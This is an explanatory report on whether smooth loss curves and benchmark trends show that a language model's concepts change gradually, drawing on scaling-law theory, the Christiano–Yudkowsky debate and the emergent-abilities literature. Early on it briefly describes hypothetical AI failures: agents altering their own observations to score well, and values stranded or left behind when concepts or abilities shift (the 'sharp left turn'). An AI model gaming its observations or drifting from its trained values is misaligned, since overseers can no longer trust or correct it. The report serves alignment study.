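# Whether smooth loss curves and benchmark trends rule out sudden changes in a model's internal concepts

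## The argument from smooth curves, and what its terms mean

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict what comes next in text by training on a very large body of it. When developers train such a model for longer, or build a bigger one, its average prediction error usually falls along a smooth curve, and scores that combine many tests of ability tend to rise steadily. Some people infer from these trends that a model's internal picture of the world also changes gradually, an inference this report calls the argument from smooth curves. If they are right, no sudden change in that picture will leave a model with values that depend on concepts it no longer uses. Others reply that an average can change smoothly while something inside the model changes abruptly.

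The worry about stranded values is older than large language models. It comes from work on idealised agents whose goals are given by a utility function, which gives every possible state of affairs a number for how desirable it is. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes defining that function over the objects in an environment model that the agent learns. The designer writes a specification intended to match certain objects once the agent represents them. Part of the background is an argument by Ring and Orseau that agents will alter their own observations to score well, whatever the actual state of the world. A goal about objects is meant to concern the world rather than the agent's observations, but it then depends on how the learned model divides the world into objects.

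This possible failure is called an ontological crisis, a term from de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). For example, an agent that uses classical physics might have the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, with "temperature" defined in terms of the movement of atoms. If quantum mechanics replaces its physics, atoms are no longer basic, and the new theory may not refer to them at all. The agent then cannot plan towards its goal until the goal is translated into the new terms.

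Developers shape a present-day language model's conduct with examples, ratings and written principles, rather than by writing a utility function into it. What the model learns from this training presumably relies on concepts it already has, such as *person*, *harm* or *lie*. The older worry about utility functions therefore applies only by analogy, but the analogy is close enough to raise a question. If later training changed the model's concept of a person, would its disposition not to harm people still cover the same beings?

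### Loss, benchmarks and three kinds of curve

Text reaches a language model as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. The penalty at that position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come: 0.69 for a probability of one half, 4.6 for one in a hundred. The loss is the average penalty over a body of text,

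L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens. Its unit is the nat, and lower is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2 nats is a perplexity of about 7.4, which means that the model does as well as if it were choosing blindly, each time, among seven or eight equally likely tokens. Perplexity carries the same information as loss, so a curve that is smooth in one is smooth in the other.

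A scaling law is a fitted curve, usually a power law, that relates loss to the size of the model, the amount of data or the amount of computation. A common form for size is L(N) = E + A/N^α, where N is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable weights), E is the loss that would remain at any model size because text is partly unpredictable, and A and α are constants. With α = 0.1, every tenfold increase in size cuts the part of the loss above E by about a fifth. A fitted power law is smooth by construction, but experiments have found that the losses of real models fall close to it.

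A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as the share of school mathematics problems that a model answers correctly. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one figure. Total loss and capability indices are both aggregate metrics, meaning that each is a single number averaged over many predictions or tasks.

People who call progress smooth do not always say which of three possible horizontal axes they mean.

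One is training steps. Here there is a single network, whose weights shift a little at every update, and the points on the curve are checkpoints, copies that developers save along the way. This is the only axis on which stranding can happen literally, since a value learned early sits in the same network whose concepts change later. (Developers usually do most of their training on conduct after the bulk of the text prediction, which helps. But more training often follows, and it can be extensive.)

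The horizontal axis can also be model size. Each point is then a separate network trained from random weights, so no network on the curve develops into another. A sudden difference between two sizes means that the larger network learned concepts the smaller one lacked. This makes the developers' knowledge less reliable, because a method for instilling values that worked on the small network may assume concepts that the large one does not use.

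The last axis is the sequence of released models, plotted by date. Successive releases differ in size, data, design and training method, and companies choose how far apart to space them. OpenAI's GPT-3, presented in 2020, had over a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 from the year before. A skill that grows gradually with size can be missing from one release and well developed in the next because nobody built the models in between. A trend that is smooth on one axis therefore may not be smooth on another.

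### Acquisition and restructuring

A world model is the internal structure that a model uses to represent and predict the things its data are about. Its ontology is the set of concepts that structure is built from. Because researchers cannot observe a network's ontology directly, they look for features, which are directions or components in the network's activations that respond to an identifiable property of the input, such as the text being in French. When they understand a mechanism well enough, they can also compute a progress measure, a quantity calculated from the network's internals that tracks the mechanism as it forms.

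Either acquisition or restructuring can count as a sudden change in a world model. In acquisition, a network learns something new and its existing concepts stay as they were. For example, it might learn to read Morse code within a short stretch of training, without any change to what it knew about ships, weather and people. In restructuring, other concepts replace existing ones, which no longer play their former role. For example, a network that has been sorting sea creatures by shape and habitat, with whales among the fish, might come to sort them by descent. Its old concept of a fish is then gone, and a rule that used it ("leave the fish alone") now protects a different set of animals.

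Only restructuring threatens values in the way de Blanc described. Acquisition can also be dangerous, since a model that suddenly becomes skilled at deception or intrusion is a problem whether or not its concepts have changed. But acquisition leaves in place the concepts that earlier lessons relied on. Much of the evidence about sudden change in neural networks is evidence of acquisition, which is easy to confuse with restructuring because both can appear as an abrupt improvement on some set of inputs.

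Restructuring does not always end in a crisis, either. De Blanc worked through a case small enough to solve on a computer. An agent believes that it is in a corridor with four positions, can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and wants to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc looks for a map φ from the new model's states to the old model's that lets each model simulate the other as closely as possible. He measures the mismatch by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another). The new utility function is the old one applied to the output of φ. The best map that his program found in ten runs sends ends to ends and splits the new middle position almost evenly between the two old middle ones. The agent's goal is then to stand at the right end of the longer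 corridor, which is what most people would want it to be.

In this example, the ontology changed all at once and the value survived. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies, and nobody should expect a language model to run it on itself. Still, the example shows that a sudden change need not strand a value. Whether the value survives depends on how good a translation exists between the old and new concepts, and on whether anything in the system uses it.

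### The argument in four steps

Written out, the argument from smooth curves has two premises and two conclusions.

1. Loss is smooth. It falls without jumps as training proceeds, as models grow and as new ones appear, and benchmark indices rise in the same fashion. Trends across frontier models bear on this, and so do re-analyses of benchmark scores.
2. Loss reflects the world model. A model predicts well because it represents the world well, so a large change in the representation would show in the loss. Mathematical models, experiments on small networks, token-by-token studies of loss and comparisons of equally good models all bear on this step.
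3. Therefore the world model changes smoothly. Comparisons of features across checkpoints test this directly, without going through the loss.
4. Therefore training on values can keep up. Developers can correct a model's values as its concepts drift, and never face a model whose old lessons have lost their meaning. The evidence here concerns what happens to learned values and behaviour when something inside a model changes.

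The second step is the weakest, because "reflects" can mean two things. A better world model plausibly gives a lower loss, other things being equal. But the argument depends on the stronger claim that every large change in the world model visibly changes the total loss. That claim can fail in at least two ways. First, a change may matter for only a small fraction of the text, so that a steep improvement there disappears into the average. This is a hidden breakthrough, an abrupt gain on some data, or along some direction in the weights, that the total loss does not show. One would expect this when a model acquires a rare skill. Second, the new concepts may predict about as well as the old ones did, so that there is no gain to detect anywhere. This is possible only with restructuring, and it is the harder case for the argument because no closer inspection of the loss would reveal it.

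The last step also has gaps. It assumes that training on values continues while the concepts change, and that someone would notice slow drift. Unchecked drift can eventually change a concept a great deal. An abrupt change does not by itself defeat the conclusion either, as the corridor shows. In the AI risk scenario called the sharp left turn, a system's abilities suddenly generalise to new domains and its values fail to follow. The scenario requires both, and a jagged curve would establish only the sudden change in abilities.

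A better-known argument also starts from falling loss. *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]* lists the steps that lead people to expect general intelligence from scaled-up language models, starting with the premise that the scaling of loss will continue. The post does not accept this argument, and predicted that larger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. Later models have contradicted that prediction. Doubts about what a falling loss implies do not favour either caution or alarm about AI progress.

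### The dispute of 2021

The fullest debate about how much we can infer from smooth curves took place in 2021 between Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had worked at OpenAI, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. They were arguing about whether powerful AI would arrive gradually, not about the four steps above as such. But Christiano's case for gradualism is the best available support for trusting the curves, and most objections to trusting them come from Yudkowsky's reply.

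Christiano made his case in a 2018 essay, *Takeoff Speeds*, which he and Yudkowsky discussed in September 2021. He held that there will be very powerful AI before there is incredibly powerful AI, and made this testable by predicting that world output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. His reasoning was that people build AI systems to be useful, so they will try to improve usefulness in every way they can, and it will therefore improve much more linearly than an accidental by-product would.

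When Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to the subject that November, Christiano expressed the view as two rules of thumb. If many people are working on a problem and making slow, steady progress, a giant jump is surprising. And if a problem is worth a lot of money, many people will generally be working on it. He presented these as typical patterns rather than guarantees, and offered to bet on almost any benchmark Yudkowsky named. The strength of the position is that it explains why progress would be smooth. In a crowded field, somebody has usually made the first half of any large gain before anybody can make all of it at once.

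Yudkowsky and Christiano tested their views on a new case, EfficientZero, a program that learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames and achieved a median score about 2.8 times that of the previous best method. Yudkowsky considered this line of research central and thought that such a large gain might straightforwardly falsify Christiano's view. Christiano replied that people had been working on the benchmark for a few years and that results had improved fairly quickly throughout. The benchmark had not been a significant focus of MuZero, the earlier DeepMind program on which EfficientZero built. An outside estimate was that EfficientZero needed about a quarter as much data, and Christiano said that gains of four, two and four times in successive years would not be mind-blowing. Both men could reconcile the result with their views. Christiano conceded that it might count as evidence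 for Yudkowsky, depending on how widely Yudkowsky had spread his predictions beforehand.

Yudkowsky replied that knowing the perplexities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, or the percentage by which the loss fell, would give "a pretty meaningless concept" of how far ahead the later model was. He preferred to ask how much more data or computation the old method would have needed to catch up, and Christiano agreed that this was the natural unit for Atari. This measures the gap better, but it still doesn't show which abilities appear at which point along the way. Yudkowsky's deeper complaint was that nobody could have predicted from the loss curve the value at which a model would start to do something new.

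In the September session with Christiano, Yudkowsky had already remarked that in any development one can find a stage that is continuous in some sense, but he thought this settled very little. In a nuclear pile, each fission sets off on average k further fissions. The difference between k = 0.999 and k = 1.001 is only two parts in a thousand, yet after ten thousand generations a reaction with the lower value has shrunk to about one part in 22,000 of its starting strength, while one with the higher value has grown about 22,000-fold. He made the same point about human evolution. By his reckoning, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the brain technology that humans have, but far less than 10% of the effect on the world.

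Yudkowsky also said that he expected world economic output, a very broad aggregate, to stay on trend until powerful AI broke the trend. An observation supports one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more likely under the first. If someone who expects abrupt underlying changes also expects the total to look smooth, a smooth total is weak evidence against their view. This also makes Yudkowsky's position hard to test before the break occurs. When Christiano pressed him on this, Yudkowsky admitted that on his own view the future is mostly unpredictable, with rare exceptions.

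Christiano's answer about the chimpanzees bears more directly on internal concepts than anything else in the debate. He wrote in the 2018 essay that evolution was not selecting for usefulness. It changes continuously on the narrow measure it optimises and "can change extremely rapidly on other metrics". He sees human technology as similar, since features that nobody is optimising change fast all the time. In a language model's pretraining, the optimised quantity is the loss, and the arrangement of the model's concepts is one of the other metrics. The gradualist's own principle therefore gives a reason to expect smooth loss but no particular expectation about the concepts. A defender of the argument from smooth curves could try to repair it by having developers measure the stability of concepts and train for it, so that it too became an optimised quantity. But that would be a reason to trust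 the new measurements, and the argument would no longer rely on the loss curve.

A smaller exchange in November points the same way. Christiano and Yudkowsky were discussing machine translation, and Christiano remarked that transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models, are not very visible on a graph of translation quality against time. Yudkowsky answered that an earlier technique for training deep networks probably wasn't visible on such a graph either, but that nobody could reproduce modern results without what had grown out of it. For Christiano's purpose, forecasting performance, it hardly mattered whether one called a new design fundamental or routine. For the question of what goes on inside a model it matters a good deal. Here is a complete change of machinery, by the gradualist's own account, with no obvious kink in the curve. (It is a change between systems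 that people designed, admittedly, and so only a parallel to what might happen within one network during training.)

In another dialogue from the same series, Yudkowsky too made a concession, telling Ngo that GPT-3's ability to memorise shallow patterns was some evidence for a view close to Christiano's. He had expected progress to depend more on deep, general machinery that comes in large pieces. A system that improves by accumulating many shallow patterns might well change gradually inside.

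Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, took a position between the two in 2022. He likes trends but thinks most of his colleagues rely on them too heavily. He argued that increases in quantity regularly produce changes in kind, an idea he took from the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 argument that "more is different". For example, a small lump of uranium is inert, but a large enough one explodes. Steinhardt also distinguished two terms that others often conflate. He used "emergence" for any qualitative change that comes from an increase in scale, even a quite gradual one, and "phase transition" for a qualitative change that happens sharply, over a short stretch of training or scale.

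Steinhardt's examples come from the history of the field. A gigabyte of storage cost more than $100,000 in 1981 and about $9,000 in 1990, and during that period statistical translation, an idea from 1949, became practical at IBM. GPT-3's models went from 5 to 25 on a standard translation score between roughly 100 million and 400 million parameters, though nobody had trained them specifically to translate from a few examples. Steinhardt counted four such shifts, around 1995, 2015, 2020 and 2021, and concluded that breaks in trend were becoming more frequent, so people who extrapolate trends should extrapolate that one too. He granted that selection and the vividness of recent events probably bias the list, and four hand-picked dates are thin support for an acceleration. Researchers call abilities like the translation result emergent, meaning that a stated test finds them in larger models but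 not in smaller ones, and they dispute whether these abilities appear abruptly or only seem to because of the scoring. His cases are also all changes in what systems could do or in what became practical to build. They are evidence against predicting future behaviour from a smooth curve, but they don't show whether a model that gains an ability keeps the concepts it had.

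## Mathematical models: what a smooth total implies about its parts

In a mathematical model of learning, we know exactly what each part does and can work out how the total loss behaves. Such models can therefore test the second step of the argument from smooth curves, the claim that a large change in the world model would show in the loss. In several of them, parts that change abruptly add up to a smooth total, so the claim fails as a matter of logic, though it might still hold for real networks. The models differ in what the parts are, and that difference matters more for the question of stranded values than the result they share.

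### Skills that arrive whole

The best-known of these models comes from Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*. They suppose that what a language model knows comes in indivisible pieces, which they call quanta by analogy with Planck's packets of energy. A quantum might be a fact, a small algorithm or a rule of grammar ("skill" is a plainer word for it). They assume that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the most useful skills first. They also assume that the demand for skills falls off as a power law, so that the kth most common skill helps with a share of tokens

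pₖ = k^−(α+1) / ζ(α+1),

where α is a positive constant and ζ(α+1), the sum of k^−(α+1) over all k, makes the shares add up to one.

Suppose that each token calls for exactly one skill, and that the average penalty on such a token is b nats before the network learns the skill and a nats afterwards. A network with the first n skills pays a on the tokens those skills cover and b on all the others. Its excess over the lowest achievable loss is therefore b − a times the combined share of the skills it still lacks:

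Lₙ − a = (b − a) Σₖ₍ₖ>ₙ₎ pₖ ≈ (b − a) n^−α / (α ζ(α+1)).

Approximating the sum with an integral gives a power law in n, even though no skill in the model improves gradually.

Take α = 0.5 and let each skill save 2 nats every time it applies. The most common skill then serves 38% of tokens, and learning it lowers the total by 0.77 nats, a drop that nobody could miss. The tenth lowers it by 0.024. By the time the network has ten thousand skills, the excess loss is about 0.015 nats and the next skill serves roughly one token in 2.6 million. On those tokens the penalty falls by 2 nats at a stroke, while the total falls by 0.00000077, under a millionth of a nat. (Exponents for real language models are much smaller. At 0.083, the value that Michaud and colleagues measured across a family of open models, ten thousand skills would leave an excess of about 0.9 nats, and the next one would be worth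 about seven millionths.)

Michaud and colleagues derive loss curves from assumptions about what limits n, the number of skills a model learns. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n grows in proportion to model size N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). If the time needed to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, n grows with training steps S as S^(1/(α+1)), and the excess loss falls as S^(−α/(α+1)). With α = 0.5, the excess loss falls as N^(−1/2) and S^(−1/3). In both cases, the smooth fall in loss comes from the growing number of learned skills.

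They also built a task that fits the assumptions. It combines 500 small problems, and in each one the network must determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 100-bit string is odd or even. Extra bits in the input indicate which problem to solve, and the frequencies of the problems follow a power law with α = 0.4. During training, the network's loss on each problem stayed level and then dropped, at different times for different problems, while the overall loss declined smoothly. So the mechanism operates in a network trained in the ordinary way, provided the data have the right structure.

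Whether text has that structure is a question for studies that break down language-model loss token by token. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns is discrete. For values, though, it matters more that the quantization model treats a network's state as a list of skills that only grows. The only hidden change it predicts is therefore the acquisition of new skills, never the displacement of old ones. Michaud and colleagues do raise the possibility that scaling might totally change what networks learn rather than add to it, but they leave this to future studies of networks' internals.

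### How much a smooth total rules out

The same arithmetic supports the best point made by the argument's defenders, which is that a smooth loss curve can rule out sudden improvements that are large and widespread enough. If a sudden change lowers the loss by Δ on a fraction f of tokens and leaves the rest unchanged, the total falls by fΔ. Suppose a researcher can detect a step of 0.005 nats on a loss curve. A sudden gain of 1 nat then goes undetected only if it affects fewer than one token in 200, and a gain of 0.05 nats only if it affects fewer than one in ten. A gain of 0.1 nats on more than half of all tokens would produce a step of over 0.05 nats, more than ten times the smallest detectable step, so a well-measured curve without such a step rules out that improvement.

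In the worked example, learning the thousandth through ten-thousandth skills lowers the loss by about 0.033 nats in total. Each skill's effect is too small to see on the loss curve, but if a network learned them all in one short stretch of training, the drop would be obvious. A smooth curve therefore rules out a great many abilities arriving at once.

Defenders can add that the concepts that matter for values are common. People appear in a large share of all text, so a new concept of a person that greatly improved prediction wherever people appear would have a large f and a large Δ, and its effect would have to show in the total loss.

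Redrawing such a concept may not improve prediction by much. Two concepts of a person that agree on ordinary adults may differ over embryos, animals, the dead or fictional characters, but these cases take up little text. A change of 0.3 nats on one token in a thousand moves the total by only 0.0003, even though a rule about persons may depend on the concept staying the same in those cases. The bound also limits only the net change. The total changes by the sum of fᵢΔᵢ, where fᵢ is the share of tokens in group i and Δᵢ is the change in loss on them, so worse prediction on some groups can cancel better prediction on others. If new concepts predict just as well as the old ones, Δ is zero and the bound doesn't rule out any such change.

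### Stages in learning, and concepts that split

Michaud's group assumed that skills arrive abruptly. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, derived the abruptness from the rules of training for deep linear networks, which are simple enough to solve exactly. The network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as being able to fly. It multiplies the input by one matrix of weights and the result by a second. Since two matrices multiply into one, the second adds nothing new to what the network can compute, but it changes how the network learns.

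Saxe and colleagues split the statistical relation between items and properties into independent patterns, called modes, each with a strength s. In a miniature world of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, one mode separates animals from plants, another the bird from the fish, and another the tree from the flower. If training starts from small random weights, the strength with which the network expresses a mode at time t is

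a(t) = s e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the strength at the start and τ is a unit of time that depends on the learning rate. The curve is S-shaped, with a long wait, a steep rise and a levelling off at s. Each matrix grows in proportion to the other, so a mode that is almost absent from both hardly grows at all. The time a mode takes is roughly proportional to 1/s, so the network learns strong modes first. A network with a single matrix has no such wait. It approaches each mode along a simple exponential and learns them all at about the same time.

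A mode's rise is abrupt only relative to the wait before it. If a mode starts at a millionth of its final strength, then by the formula it takes about 5.8 τ/s to reach a tenth of that strength and another 2.2 τ/s to reach nine tenths. Smaller starting weights lengthen the wait without changing the duration of the rise, so the rise can be arbitrarily short relative to the wait. But the wait grows only logarithmically as the starting strength shrinks, so an extremely sharp rise would need extremely small starting weights.

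With only three or four modes, the total error of such a network falls in visible steps. A smooth total requires many modes learned at staggered times. *Emergence and scaling laws in SGD learning of shallow neural networks* (Ren, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar result for a nonlinear network that learns to imitate a sum of many artificial neurons with unequal weights. The network learns each neuron in an abrupt transition, and these transitions, spread over different timescales, add up to a smooth power law. Both the abruptness and the smoothness result from the training procedure here. The proof requires the target neurons to point in mutually perpendicular directions, so that learning one does not disturb another.

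The linear theory also explains how concepts divide. Broad distinctions explain more of the data than fine ones, so they have larger s. The network first separates animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items. Earlier simulations with a more complex, nonlinear network showed the same order, and psychologists have long argued that infants' concepts develop this way.

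Mathematically, this kind of splitting mostly adds new distinctions rather than restructuring existing ones. The data fix the direction of each mode, and training changes only its strength. When the model learns to separate birds from fish, it still distinguishes animals from plants, and a rule that relied on that distinction still covers the same items.

Individual predictions can temporarily get worse even though the total error falls throughout training. When the network has separated animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, it gives the canary and the salmon the same predictions, the average of their properties. Its prediction that the salmon can fly starts near zero, climbs towards one half, and then falls back to zero. Saxe and colleagues call this an illusory correlation, and show that the single-matrix network never produces one. It happens because training reduces the error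 over all items and properties together, and the quickest way to do that sometimes increases particular errors. A rule about things that can fly, applied to the network's own predictions, would cover the salmon for part of training and then stop covering it.

### What determines which skill comes next

In the quantization model, the order in which a network learns skills depends only on how often text requires each one. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat, Sakana AI, 2026) argues that it also depends on how hard each skill is to learn given what the network can already do, which is called the skill's conditional complexity. The paper argues that the time to learn a skill is proportional to κ/p, where κ is the conditional complexity and p is the share of examples that need the skill. For example, the eighth power of a number may be hard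 to learn directly but much easier for a network that can already square.

One test of the smoothing effect trained a network on 64 parity problems, each with two relevant bits, that appeared at unequal frequencies. The loss on each problem collapsed at a different time, and it tended to collapse earlier for more common problems (the rank correlation between frequency and time was −0.80). The fall in the weighted total loss was 22.6 times as broad as the fall for the median problem. Strong smoothing therefore does not require a vast number of parts, since 64 is very few compared with what a language model learns.

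In a further experiment on how a network organises what it learns, Minniti and colleagues arranged problems in two levels, so that the answer to a "child" problem was a function of the answer to its "parent". When children came up 1.1 times as often as parents, the network learned the parents first, as if it were building on them. When children came up five times as often, it learned most of them before their parents, apparently by a more direct route. The functions were the same both times, but the change in frequencies had changed which computations the network had available to reuse.

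Besides parity, Minniti and colleagues studied a three-layer transformer that learned from 300 examples to write numerals as English words. They divided its training into 13 candidate units. Three formed almost entirely within the first interval between checkpoints, and the others formed in separate bands between about 250 and 1,500 steps. A simplified model built from the units chose the same next word as the transformer 84.7% of the time. Their method did not force learning to occur in steps, so the bands are some evidence that it did. But the rules for naming numbers are compact and well understood, and the team has not tested the theory on natural language, where they accept that complex skills may develop gradually. As in the older model, units are never lost once acquired.

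A rival account explains the order of learning by competition between skills. In *Physics of Skill Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on two unrelated parity problems, one ten times rarer than the other. The network made rapid progress on the rare problem only after it had learned the common one. The rare problem took about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times its rarity might suggest. They attribute this to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in weights. Widely used optimisers such as Adam rescale the gradient, so the size of a step depends only loosely on the size of the gradient. While the common problem's gradient is much larger, it determines the direction of nearly every step. Once that gradient shrinks, the network learns the rare problem at almost full speed. In a simplified simulation with plain gradient descent, the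 rare skill's delay instead grew in proportion to its rarity.

Liu and colleagues condense the competition into one equation. If uᵢ is the part of skill i still to be learned, then

duᵢ/dt = −η pᵢuᵢ / (Σⱼ pⱼuⱼ + N₀),

where η sets the speed and N₀ stands for wasted effort. Dividing one skill's equation by another's gives u₂ = u₁^(p₂/p₁). If the second skill is ten times rarer, 79% of it remains to be learned when the network is nine tenths of the way through the first. If it is half as common, only 32% remains. The domino pattern thus needs very unequal frequencies, and in their simulations it held for the first few skills under a steep power law, while other skills had smoother curves. Far down a power law, neighbours are almost equally common: with α = 0.5, the 100th and 101st skills differ in frequency by 1.5%. The equation has a network learning them practically together. Even a theory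 made of separate skills, then, does not guarantee that each arrives with a jolt.

### Two solutions that trade places

None of these models lets a network replace what it has learned. The free-energy argument from singular learning theory does. Singular learning theory is a branch of statistics, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, for models in which many different parameter settings make the same predictions, as they do in neural networks. It describes Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner begins with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it on n samples. The result is called the posterior. For the region of weights around a given solution, Watanabe's formula is, to leading order,

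F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where F is the region's free energy, L is the loss of its best solution and λ, the learning coefficient, measures how complex that solution is. In simple cases λ is half the number of independent directions in which a small movement of the weights raises the loss. The posterior gives each region a share proportional to e^−F, so nearly all the probability goes to the region with the lowest free energy.

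Now compare a simple solution A with a more complex and more accurate solution B. Let ΔL be the amount by which B's loss is lower, and Δλ the amount by which its learning coefficient is higher. A has the lower free energy as long as nΔL is less than Δλ log n. With more data the first term overtakes the second, and the posterior moves to B. They trade places when

ΔL = Δλ log n / n.

For Δλ = 1,000 and n = 10⁹, the gap is about 2 × 10⁻⁵ nats, far too small to see on a loss curve. The switch from A to B is also quick. Near the crossing, each additional sample shifts the log odds by about 2 × 10⁻⁵, so half a million samples, or 0.05% of the data, move the odds from 150 to 1 in favour of A to 150 to 1 in favour of B. The derivation doesn't require A and B to resemble each other, so they could represent the world in entirely different ways.

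The gap in loss also depends on Δλ. If Δλ were ten million at the same n, the gap would be 0.2 nats, which would be easy to notice. With ten trillion samples, the same Δλ would give a gap of only about 3 × 10⁻⁵ nats. A solution with a much lower loss takes over early, so later switches are between solutions with similar loss.

Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, checked the theory on a network that has to compress six features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. Its solutions include regular polygons, with one corner for each feature that the network represents. A pentagon leaves out the sixth feature and has λ = 7 and a loss of 0.069. A hexagon includes all six and has λ = 8.5 and a loss of 0.048. The posterior did move between polygons as the theory predicted. The passage from pentagon to hexagon adds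 a feature, but it also disturbs the old ones, because the angle between neighbours shrinks from 72 to 60 degrees. Anything that read the old features from their exact former directions would be slightly off. (They still stand for the same inputs, so this is a mild case of restructuring at most. And with so few samples involved, the drop in loss is large enough to see.)

Whether the free-energy argument applies to language models is disputed, because gradient descent is not Bayesian learning. A posterior assigns probability to every region at once and can shift it to a distant one. Gradient descent moves from one set of weights to a neighbouring set, so it may never find B, or may reach it through many intermediate stages. Chen and colleagues did observe ordinary training move through the polygons, with plateaus and sudden drops in loss, and the estimated λ rose at each drop. They hypothesize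 that a Bayesian transition underlies each of these drops. For now, the argument establishes only that wholesale replacement with almost no change in loss is possible for a Bayesian learner.

### The same curve from gradual parts

Some theories derive power-law loss without any jumps, so a power law is not by itself evidence of hidden jumps. One such theory, by Sharma and Kaplan and discussed by Michaud and colleagues, is geometric. Suppose that the data lie on a d-dimensional surface and that a network with N parameters can divide it into about N cells, each about N^(−1/d) wide. If the network approximates a smooth function by a flat piece in each cell, its error is proportional to the square of the width, and its squared error to N^(−4/d). An exponent of 0.083 would correspond to about 48 dimensions. In this theory, a larger network divides the same surface into smaller cells, and no skill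 arrives at a particular moment. Other theories divide the error into modes whose strengths follow a power-law spectrum, and the network makes steady progress on each.

A short calculation shows why the total cannot separate the two families. Let part k have weight pₖ, proportional to k^−(α+1), and let the share of it still unlearned at time t be g(pₖt). Here g can be any reasonable curve that falls from one to zero, and rarer parts follow the same curve more slowly. For large t, the excess loss is

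Σ pₖ g(pₖt) ≈ C t^−α/(α+1).

The shape of g affects only the constant C. With α = 0.5 and pₖ = k^−1.5, a g that drops from one to zero in a single step gives C = 2, and a g that decays exponentially from the start gives C = 1.79. Changing the unit of time slightly removes this difference. Two networks could therefore have the same loss curve even if one gains each skill in an instant and the other improves at all of them continuously.

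Which family of mathematical models applies may depend on the data. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* derives both from percolation, the physics of how linked points join into clusters. In this theory, natural datasets consist either of one dominant surface with few dimensions or of separate clusters whose sizes follow a power law. The surface leads to gradual refinement and the clusters lead to discrete subtasks, but loss follows a power law in both cases.

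Fitting loss as a joint function of model size and data can distinguish more than fitting a single curve can. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters, on four amounts of text, which they repeated as often as was useful. The widely used Chinchilla formula adds a penalty for limited model size to a separate penalty for limited data, which implies that extra text helps small and large models equally. In the experiments, extra text helped large models more. A formula derived from the quantization model, in which size and data jointly limit the number of skills, had a typical error of 0.0125 nats, compared with 0.0265 for Chinchilla, and used one fewer adjustable constant. Adding a constant to soften the limit reduced the error to 0.0080 nats.

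That is a real success for the picture of separate skills, but the fits test how size and data combine, and a theory with gradual parts could combine them in the same way. Xu and colleagues mention a concurrent theory with the same scaling behaviour. A smooth total can rule out sudden gains that are large and widespread, or large numbers of sudden gains that happen at the same time. It cannot otherwise show whether the parts change gradually or abruptly. It also cannot show whether a network that has just improved by a hundred-thousandth of a nat has added a concept or replaced one set of concepts with another.

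## Benchmark scores re-analysed: are emergent abilities an artefact of measurement?

Mathematical models show that parts that change abruptly can add up to a smooth total, but they don't show whether language models have such parts. In 2022 many researchers thought benchmarks had revealed some, because large models seemed to suddenly become able to do tasks at which smaller ones had only guessed. Within a year another group argued that the change looked sudden because of how researchers had scored the answers. This dispute bears most directly on the claim that performance improves without jumps, which is the first step of the argument from smooth curves. People on both sides have also drawn conclusions from it about what happens inside the models, but those conclusions are harder to defend.

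### The abilities of 2022

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. They wrote that, on a graph of score against scale, performance stays close to random guessing up to some critical point and then rises well above it. They called this change in behaviour a phase transition and collected examples from several families of models.

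| Ability | Model family | Parameters at which it appeared | Training computation (operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU benchmark) | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Doing better on word problems by writing out the steps | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
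| Truthful answers to questions that invite falsehoods | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Judging a word's meaning in context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

GPT-3 had failed the test in the last row at every size, and its developers suggested that the network's design might be to blame. Google's PaLM, a larger model with much the same design, later passed it. But the threshold for a task can differ between models. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA models with at least twice as many parameters did not. Following written instructions at first seemed to require 68 billion parameters, but other teams soon got models with 11 billion and 1.3 billion to do it.

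These graphs compare models of different sizes, so they cannot show one network's concepts changing. The definition doesn't require a sudden change either, since an ability could grow steadily between the sizes that developers built. Readers nevertheless took the message to be that large models change suddenly and unpredictably. The work was widely read, with more than 5,500 citations according to the review *Emergence* (2025). Wei compiled a list of 137 abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

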